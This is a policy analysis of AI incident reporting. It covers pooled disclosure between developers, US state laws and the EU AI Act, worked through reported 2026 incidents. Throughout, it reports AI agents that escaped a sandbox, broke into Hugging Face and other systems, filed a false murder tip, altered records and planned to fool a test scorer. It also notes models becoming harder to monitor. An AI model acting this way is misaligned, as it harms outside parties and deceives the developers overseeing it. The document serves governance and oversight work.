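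The Medicare case suggests the opposite. OpenAI waited four weeks after logging the breach before it told the agency, and the public learned of it from the prime minister. Even a candid developer can expect bad publicity. Anthropic's October report described mostly minor events, but it led to headlines about a fake murder tip. Its rivals could learn from the report without suffering any of that publicity, so each company has reason to disclose less than would be best for all of them. Companies also have a competitive reason to withhold details, because a full account of a failure may reveal how they train their models.

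The cases in the table above cannot show how much companies hold back, because any failure that a company found and kept secret is missing from it. A developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents, may not have looked for them, or may have decided not to disclose them. Voluntary disclosure clearly happens and has been useful, but outsiders cannot tell these three situations apart. A requirement to search and report would help only if someone could check that companies complied. In October the White House said that AI companies must notify affected parties, which suggests that officials no longer wanted to rely on the companies' goodwill.

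### A simple model of the wait

A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows how much time pooling discoveries could save and how easily that saving can shrink. Suppose the models of n developers all have the same hidden failure, and each developer has a probability p of finding it in a given month. A developer working alone then takes 1/p months on average to find it, or 10 months if p = 0.1.

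If the developers tell each other immediately, the wait ends as soon as any of them finds the failure. When each of n developers has a chance p of finding it in a given month, the chance that all of them miss it is (1−p)^n, so the average wait is 1/(1−(1−p)^n) months. For five developers and p = 0.1, the chance that all miss it is 0.9^5, or about 59 percent, and the average wait is 2.4 months.

Without sharing, one of the five developers still finds the failure after 2.4 months on average, but the other four have to keep looking. The next discovery takes about 2.9 months more, and the ones after that take 3.7, 5.3 and 10 months, because fewer developers are still searching each time. These waits add up to about 24 months. The exact average time until the last developer finds the failure is 22 months, because two developers sometimes find it in the same month.

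When a discovery means that an outsider has been hurt, the number of discoveries matters as much as the wait. Without sharing, the failure will eventually be discovered five times. With immediate sharing and an immediate fix, the average falls to about 1.2 discoveries. It stays above one because more than one developer sometimes finds the failure in the same month.

Developers might search less if they expect others to warn them. If each halves its effort and its monthly chance of finding a failure falls to 0.05, the five together would take 4.4 months on average to find it. That is nearly twice as long as before but less than half the time one developer would take alone at full effort. Each developer's monthly chance could fall to about 0.021, roughly a fifth of the original, before the five together were as slow as that single developer.

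Pooling also saves less time when the developers' searches overlap. Suppose that the five developers buy their tests from only two vendors, and that those who share a vendor find the failure at the same time. The pool then has two independent searches instead of five, and the wait is 5.3 months. If all five used identical tests, pooling would save no time.

| Arrangement | Average wait in months |
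|---|---|
| One developer alone | 10 |
| Last of five developers, no sharing | 22 |
| Pool of five, independent searches | 2.4 |
| Pool of five, each at half effort | 4.4 |
| Pool of five, two independent searches | 5.3 |
| Pool of five, two independent searches at half effort | 10.3 |

Reduced effort and overlap are most harmful in combination. Developers in a pool with both problems wait 10.3 months, slightly longer than a single developer working at full effort. Such a pool would still help the slowest developers, because those using the slower vendor's tests would wait 14.7 months on average if all five worked at full effort without sharing.

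Several developers could realistically run into the same failure, since they hire outside firms to build their tests. All four of Anthropic's intrusions happened in exercises from the same partner. But a vendor that finds a fault in its own setup can also warn all its clients at once, which may be the easiest way to share a discovery.

The model leaves out the time between finding a failure and telling others. OpenAI took eight weeks to disclose its agents' internet access, and a similar delay would raise the pool's average wait from 2.4 months to more than four.

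It also treats each developer's chance of finding the failure as fixed, although a warning can raise it sharply. Anthropic had overlooked its intrusions for months but found three of them within three days of OpenAI's announcement. When a failure is already in a company's records, being told what to look for may matter more than having more companies look.

### Objections

Separate discoveries have some value because five companies finding the same behavior independently is much better evidence that it is general than one company's report. An early explanation can also influence everyone who reads it, and Anthropic's first explanation was wrong. But other companies can repeat a finding in a controlled test without waiting for another organization to be hacked. Such tests are less realistic than incidents. In Anthropic's replicas, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly,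 that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the results imply for the real world. Developers would do well to share the observed behavior first and keep their explanations tentative, so that others have a reason to look for different ones.

Disclosure can also help attackers. A report may reveal a weakness in the victim's system before the victim has repaired it, or show how a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor. Anthropic didn't name the affected organizations in its October report and gave fewer details than it otherwise would have, partly to avoid exposing such weaknesses. This risk is mostly a reason to limit what a company publishes, and much less a reason not to report at all. Services Australia needed technical details about its own portal, and OpenAI could send them privately. Other developers needed only a description of the behavior and the conditions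 that led to it. The decision is harder when another developer can't build a useful test without details that would also help an attacker. A confidential channel would then be safer than a blog post, though every additional reader increases the risk of a leak.

Anthropic's own experience supports the objection that fixes may not transfer. Clearer signs that an attack was unauthorized would have restrained Opus 4.7, but Mythos 5 responded much less to the changes Anthropic tried. Anthropic also postponed a deeper study of the January intrusion, partly because it had trained the older model involved on a significantly different mix of tasks. If a lesson about training is hard to apply from one Claude model to the next, a rival with different methods should not expect to copy it directly. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in its tests.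 Another developer could reasonably try the same, but it would have to measure the result on its own models.

Fixes to a model's surroundings should be easier for other companies to adopt. Any developer can check a test environment for open internet connections, tell the model which systems are in scope and watch the logs while the test runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, and other companies could adopt similar terms without knowing how Anthropic trains Claude. These measures would probably have prevented Anthropic's four intrusions, but they would do less to address the underlying tendency.

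Finally, some companies may stop looking for failures and wait for others to warn them. The July events offer little support for this fear, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search harder. But that was a dramatic incident at a direct competitor, and a company might react differently to its hundredth routine notice. A reporting rule by itself could make the problem worse, because a company that finds nothing has nothing to report and avoids bad publicity. One remedy would be to require developers to search their own records for the same behavior after each serious notice, and to report how many runs they covered and what they found, even if they found nothing.

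## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California was the only US state with a frontier AI reporting law in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and state officials concluded that the attack was not reportable. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws define a critical safety incident in nearly the same way, so the weaknesses of California's definition are likely to reappear in the other two states.

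### What California's law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties, but every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. The law recognizes four kinds:

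- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it behaves), or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk"

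A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

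In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and every category of incident except deception requires harm to have already happened. If an agent got into a hospital's systems and was about to endanger patients, the developer might have no duty under this law to warn anyone until a patient was hurt.

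The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, describe its repairs or hand over logs, so a report with only the required contents wouldn't have enough detail for anyone to build a test from it. The developer may amend the report if it learns more later, but doesn't have to.

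Reports are exempt from California's public-records law. OES or the attorney general may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not provide for sending them to other developers. From January 1, 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymized, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are so few frontier developers, OES may have to leave out most of the useful detail to keep a company anonymous, so a rival could learn very little even about an incident that met the definition.

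Large developers must also send OES summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The reporting portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* accepts both the summaries and the incident reports. The state could learn from the summaries about troubling behavior that has hurt nobody, but only if the company chose to include it in a risk assessment.

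The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of such a developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents but face no fine under this law if they don't. Large developers must also publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and they can be liable for breaking the commitments in it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, notes that these commitments are legally binding.

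OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, and breaking that standard becomes a violation of California law. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore bind a company that chose to follow it. But the federal standard need not require any report to California, so the state might stop receiving reports from companies that switched.

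### The definition applied to the Hugging Face attack

| Category in SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights, with death or injury | No reported death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | A cyberattack without human oversight, but with no reported harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion | No |
| Loss of control, with death or injury | Agents acted outside OpenAI's control, but with no reported death or injury | No |
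| Deception of the developer | Agents altered some records and planned to fool the test's scorer | Arguable |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack had not met the threshold. His statement is clearly right for the three categories that require harm.

The deception category is more difficult. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception of the developer, and Kodama and Chen read it the same way. OpenAI's test measured how well models exploit software flaws, so running the agents in a test would not by itself have excused OpenAI from reporting. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published in July, described the exclusion too broadly when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

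The altered transcripts and the plan to fool the scorer were also evidence of deception, though Snow spoke 16 days before most of it became public. But the known alterations were small experiments, and OpenAI says none of them affected its monitors' logs, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that the agents tried but failed to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law provides no method for measuring the increase.

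A careful company could have defended either answer. Because the developer first decides whether to report an event, an unclear definition tends to result in no report, and OES has little chance to disagree about an event it never hears of. OES could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples of what it thinks the deception category covers.

Mission Local reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in response to the attack. The investigation covers one company and began only because the companies had already told the public, so it is no substitute for routine reports.

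### How the definition became narrower

California legislators narrowed SB 53 shortly before passing it. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists changes that lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. One limited certain categories of critical safety incident to events that "actually result in harm". Others dropped the independent audits that were to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

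A separate chapter on whistleblowers still defines critical safety incidents slightly more broadly, including unauthorized access to model weights that damages property, even if nobody is hurt. But that chapter protects employees who raise concerns and doesn't require the company to report anything.

The committee had little time to consider the changes. In its analysis, dated September 11, 2025, six days after the latest amendments, it warned that some groups may not have had time to update their positions. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said at the hearing that the bill had returned because it had been "substantially amended" since July, according to CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). She allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the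 bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while several business groups opposed it or wanted further changes.

Limiting the categories to actual harm has one advantage: a company usually knows whether someone has died or been injured. But the limit fits poorly with the law's stated purpose, because a model can show a dangerous capability long before it harms anyone. The Legislature wrote in its findings that reporting helps the government respond when dangerous new capabilities emerge.

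Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had used a different definition of an incident in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Under that bill, an incident could be a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Nobody had to be hurt, but the event had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He is probably right, since the agents' behavior fits both descriptions and breaking into another company is strong evidence of increased risk. OpenAI could still have argued that the potential harm was too small to count as critical.

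### The dispute over the threshold

An OES spokesperson defended the narrow rule, telling Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover every security breach at an AI company. This limit is sensible for ordinary security problems. If criminals steal an AI company's payroll records, nobody learns anything about AI models from the theft, and data breach laws may already apply. In the Hugging Face case, however, the AI company's own models carried out the attack. A rule could cover attacks like that without covering ordinary attacks on developers.

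At the August hearing, Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If OES receives no reports, its first annual report will be empty, and nobody will be able to tell whether the threshold was too high or companies were not complying.

Newsom's spokesperson replied to critics that lawmakers had designed SB 53 "to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The annual review that the law requires from the Department of Technology covers only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who must report. The Legislature would have to change what developers report on its own initiative.

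Wiener's position seems to have hardened. In July he told KQED that the law was strong but unfinished, and by September he was saying that the vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have caught the attack. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, also called the veto a mistake. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing the bill, and Khanna said federal regulation would be better.

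OpenAI then asked for a stronger law itself, saying SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining such incidents as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

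The request was a change of course for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, teased OpenAI about this history but welcomed the proposal because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, complained that AI companies cannot condemn a reckless race while fighting "commonsense guardrails". California's legislative session had only days left, which also limited what the request could achieve.

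OpenAI's definition would be a large improvement on the current one. It covers conduct that could compromise an outsider's confidential information, so it requires neither a death nor a successful theft. It would have covered the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach, but not most of the warning signs in the eight weeks before the Hugging Face attack. It would probably not have covered the message boards inside OpenAI in May and June or the attack on OpenAI's own systems in July, because these did not clearly threaten anyone else's information. The false murder tip would also fall outside it.

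The explicit extension to training would also be useful because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model halfway through training may not have reached that number, so its developer could argue that it is not yet a frontier model.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) contains the amended reporting rules. In Illinois, the General Assembly passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

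| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty begins | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination, or after learning enough for a reasonable belief | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
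| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| First annual report | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |
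| Accepting a federal equivalent | Allowed | Allowed, but the state gets copies of incident reports | Allowed only if the federal rule also requires audits |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as versions of one template, with closely matching definitions. Illinois copied California's four categories of critical safety incident almost word for word. If the Illinois law had been in force in July, the harm-based categories would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, and the argument over the deception category would have been the same.

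The shorter deadlines matter only after an event qualifies. Even then, they would not have changed when the public heard about the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI announced its part within about a day of connecting its agents to it. They would have mattered more in the Medicare case, had it been reportable. OpenAI had logged that breach by August 12 but did not tell the Australian agency until September 10. A 72-hour rule would have required a report to the state by August 15, and California's 15-day rule by August 27.

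The states' deadlines also start at different points. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident, so a company could delay reporting by taking a long time to decide what it has found. Illinois counts from when the developer has enough facts to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. New York uses both starting points, joined by "or", and doesn't specify which applies when they differ.

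Illinois's most important addition is an annual audit, which large developers must obtain from January 1, 2028. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The auditor must assess whether the company has followed its safety framework, including its procedures for identifying and responding to critical safety incidents. This could help with Bauer-Kahan's question about compliance, because an auditor can check whether a company that reports no incidents has been looking for them. But the audit clause covers the section on frameworks, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. Illinois would do well to clarify that auditors should check compliance with both.

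Illinois also charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, which California does not. The maximum penalty in Illinois rises to $3 million after a first violation. California's annual report covers only information about incidents, but the reports in New York and Illinois must also include any recommended changes to the law, which gives officials there a regular chance to propose a better definition.

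Two more states copied the basic model, which is not surprising. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine state, international and industry frameworks, found that the most demanding state proposals failed, while modest ones that resembled existing company practice became law. The political conditions behind this pattern also make it hard to widen the definition after a law passes, though the events of July may have changed those conditions.

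### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026, the AI governance research organization GovAI published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The brief argues that governments should rewrite these rules so that they produce lessons from incidents as well as notices of them. Two of its seven recommendations would widen what companies must report to include near misses, and also incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

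In California, extending the law to near misses would matter more than adding training and evaluation. SB 53 already covers internal use in principle, since every report must state whether the incident involved it. Most internal incidents fall outside the law because they hurt nobody. If legislators added training and evaluation but kept the requirement of death or injury, the Hugging Face attack would still fall below the threshold.

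GovAI's third recommendation is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. No state requires this now, so OpenAI could negotiate which questions METR and Redwood would investigate. A legal requirement could take that choice away from the company. METR proposes investigations that take weeks or months, which is much more work than a short report. A government would therefore have to reserve them for a small number of cases.

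The next two recommendations would make investigations easier. Governments should require more reliable ways to establish who an agent belongs to, and should specify which data developers must preserve. California's portal accepts reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have filed one, but at first it could not have named the developer. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but its incident rules don't require them to keep an agent's logs. A developer could file its short report on time and then delete the evidence an investigator would need.

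GovAI also recommends testing safe harbors, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. Finally, it recommends requiring developers to plan how they will fix a failure, checking whether they did, and sharing the lessons with the rest of the industry. Sharing lessons would directly address duplicated discovery. All three states let officials pass incident reports to other parts of government, but none requires officials to warn other developers about a failure that those developers might share.

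### How many reports an agency could handle

The main argument against near-miss reporting is that agencies would receive so many trivial reports that they would miss the important ones. The Frontier Model Forum warns in an issue brief that badly scoped mechanisms can be too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow rule, but the concern is legitimate. OES must review every critical safety incident report from developers, so a much wider definition would increase its work whether or not the Legislature paid for more staff.

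The number of reports would depend mostly on how the rule is worded. In Anthropic's wide search of its own records, the automatic filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, but a review of them found nothing else as serious as the four known intrusions. A rule that made companies report everything their monitors flag would be useless. A rule covering any agent that enters an outsider's system without permission would have produced four reports. Extending it to false or unauthorized submissions to public authorities would have added the murder tip and 20 visa applications, for a total of 25 reports from one company, which a small office could read.

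Near misses would add many more reports, though nobody knows how many. If the highest ratio estimated in medicine, 300 near misses for each harmful event, also held for AI, Anthropic's four intrusions would imply about 1,200 near misses. Staff could not investigate each one, but they could look for patterns if the reports arrived in a consistent format.

Companies would also need to know what counts as one event. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a single message board. One report describing the board and how it grew would help an official more than thousands of separate entries, so the rule should let developers group related actions. It should also require an update if the grouped actions become more serious. Otherwise, a company could file one mild description in May and never mention the attack in July.

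In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) advise California to decide early how it will sort incident reports by urgency and importance. They expect choices like this to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. They also argue that California must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Sorting reports well would let the state collect more of them. One member of the writing group has since joined OES, which will be responsible for sorting the reports.

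California could build such a system partly from its existing reporting requirements. Developers could report quickly when an agent gets into an outsider's systems, disables monitoring or deceives its developer, even if no one is hurt. They could include less serious near misses in the summaries that large developers already send every quarter. Officials could then read the few urgent reports immediately and search the larger set for recurring failure modes. Companies could still classify a serious event as minor, so an auditor or the state would need to check a sample of the less serious entries.

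Wider coverage would burden developers too. Their engineers would spend time writing up events that turn out not to matter, and staff might avoid recording awkward behavior if every record could become a report. Still, the large developers already search their own logs for such behavior, so much of the added work would be classifying and describing what they find. The present rule also puts outsiders at risk, because they may be the next to suffer a failure that a developer kept to itself.

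### Open models and smaller developers

All of these proposals still focus on the companies with the largest models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) summarize a memo on New York's law that they wrote for the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University. They argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, because an agent's danger also depends on its autonomy, where it is used and which tools it controls. They cite a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapted as it spread.

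The computing threshold leaves out some smaller developers. A company that trains a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations has no duty to report, even if customers use the model in agents with wide access to their systems. A company that adapts someone else's large model is probably exempt too, because California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving smaller models. In its findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

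The original developer of an open model, whose weights anyone can download, may be large enough for the law to cover, but it usually can't see what people do with the model on their own computers. Businesses that run the model have the logs, but the legal duty to report stays with the developer. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including those who deploy the models. CSIS notes that the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have covered companies that provide computing power.

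Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because, he said, its focus on the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security". SB 53 still kept a computing threshold, and there are good practical reasons for one. A developer can estimate its computing use in advance, and the threshold keeps the number of regulated companies small. If every business using an AI agent had to report under the same rules, the state would have to deal with many thousands of organizations, most with no safety staff.

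It might be more realistic to extend the duty only to agents that can act on outside systems without a person approving each step, and only when they cause a serious incident on those systems. Smaller organizations would also need an easy way to report. Matias and Zhang recommend infrastructure that reduces the burden of reporting, along with common standards for describing an incident and analyzing its causes. California's public portal could be a starting point, but a business whose agent causes an incident has no duty to use it, and OES has no duty to review what the business sends.

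## Serious-incident reporting under the EU AI Act

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to one regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the attack. The answer depends on how the Act defines a serious incident and whether it applies to a model that its developer is still testing.

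### The duty in Article 55

Article 55 of the Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning models powerful enough that a failure could do large-scale harm across the EU. A provider is a company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market. Kodama and Chen give the threshold as 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in the US state laws, and say the AI Office can grant waivers.

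The duty has applied since August 2, 2025. Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They must also report possible corrective measures, which California's law doesn't require. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. For these providers, "without undue delay" is the only deadline in the Act itself.

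The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This trigger requires actual harm, so even an alarming near miss doesn't count, but its threshold is much lower than California's. One serious injury or serious damage to property can be enough, whether or not anyone lost control of the model.

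### What the Code of Practice adds

The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how developers can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety and security. Meta has not, so it must show by other means that it complies. The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies in this position may receive more requests for information.

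Signatories agree to deadlines that depend on the type of harm. Kodama and Chen list these deadlines, and the list does not match the Act's definition.

| Type of incident | Deadline in the Code | Listed in the Act's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes, if also irreversible |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No |
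| Death of a person | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Yes |

The cybersecurity row is the most relevant to the incidents of 2026, and it is the only one without a counterpart in the Act.

A first report under the Code need only cover the dates, the harm, the model involved, the events that led to the incident, and what the developer has done about it. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must include a root-cause analysis and any related patterns the developer found while monitoring the model.

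Reporting in stages suits incidents like these, in which the facts emerge slowly. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, OpenAI has since apologized to Australia for its handling of the Medicare breach and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

The final report must also contain far more than California's short statement. Its root-cause analysis has to cover the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. For the Hugging Face attack, that would include the prompt, which OpenAI left out of its public report. A third-party evaluator with such a report could probably build a test from it.

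However, the developer writes the analysis, and the Code doesn't require anyone outside the company to check it. OpenAI's July explanation of why its agents attacked Hugging Face changed only after outsiders read the transcripts. A developer working alone could make a similar mistake in good faith in its report to the AI Office.

Developers must keep their documentation of an incident for at least five years. This requirement doesn't clearly cover the raw logs of runs that nobody has yet recognized as incidents. Anthropic found its January intrusion in records at least six months old, and would have had nothing to document if it had already deleted them.

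### Which parts are binding

Only the Act is binding law. The Code gives signatories a recognized way to show that they comply with the Act, so a signatory that missed the Code's five-day deadline would not automatically have broken the law. But it would struggle to argue that it had reported "without undue delay" after promising to report within five days.

Commission guidance has even less force. The Commission has published a template for reporting serious incidents that involve these models and has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. This is weaker than a safe harbor, because a company could still be fined or sued over the events it reports.

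These rules are easy to confuse with the draft guidance on Article 73, which applies to high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act that includes some systems used in hiring and policing. Providers of those systems report to national authorities. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the draft.

### OpenAI's notice and the Commission's response

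OpenAI had notified the AI Office by August 26, when Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* linked to an earlier Euractiv story about the notice. The notice's exact date and contents remain unclear. If the Code's five-day reporting period began on July 21, when OpenAI announced its part in the attack, the first report was due by July 26.

In the same week of August, the Commission used its new enforcement powers for the first time, sending leading developers general requests for information about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On October 9, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information about the attacks from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission says its panel of independent scientific advisers held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents the same day.

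Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was "investigating" both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), the AI Office had found that the documents both companies had already handed over voluntarily were insufficient. Fischer and Presta describe this as a judgment on OpenAI's incident report, but it is unclear whether those documents included the formal notice.

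Neither account explains what was missing, but the Commission's follow-up questions give some indication. According to a Commission spokesperson, as summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A careful report on one attack could easily have left out most of this.

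The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by early December. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that it was preparing to open them, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The October reports, and Fischer and Presta in November, used "investigation" in its everyday sense, to mean that the Commission was gathering facts. It had not formally accused either company of breaking the law.

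### Powers and fines since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Developers must now answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models. The Commission can evaluate a model, order its developer to reduce a risk, and restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn.

*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, that is €300 million, far above California's maximum. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. This power may be more useful than the reporting duty, because the Commission can ask about an event without first proving that it was a serious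 incident.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before these powers began. By then the reporting duty had been in force for almost a year, but OpenAI might argue that the Commission cannot fine it for anything it did before August 2. That argument would not cover incomplete answers to the later requests.

### Whether the attack was a serious incident

Fischer and Presta doubt that the attack fits the Act's definition of a serious incident. The attack killed or injured nobody, and in their view it did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. They acknowledge that the Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but point out that this guidance isn't binding. On their reading, the definition excludes the attack for much the same reason that California's does.

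They support this doubt by citing *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), but that article concludes that the attack was reportable, although future incidents may not be.

The definition leaves room for that conclusion. It covers indirect results, so the cost of cleaning up and rebuilding compromised systems might count as harm to property, although someone would have to decide how much harm is "serious". Protecting personal data is also a fundamental right in the EU, so if agents had obtained personal data about Hugging Face's European users, the Commission could argue that the incident had breached obligations protecting that right. Neither argument is certain to succeed, and both depend on details that a company may not know when it has to decide whether to report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and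 Llerena, 2026) raises the same problem about the US state laws. A report is supposed to produce information about an event, so it makes little sense to require that information before the report.

OpenAI had a stronger reason to report under the Code, which it has signed. Breaking into another company's servers is a serious cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense, and the Code sets a deadline for reporting such breaches. OpenAI may therefore have owed the report under its voluntary commitment but not under the law, which helps explain the title of Hennis (2026), *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*.

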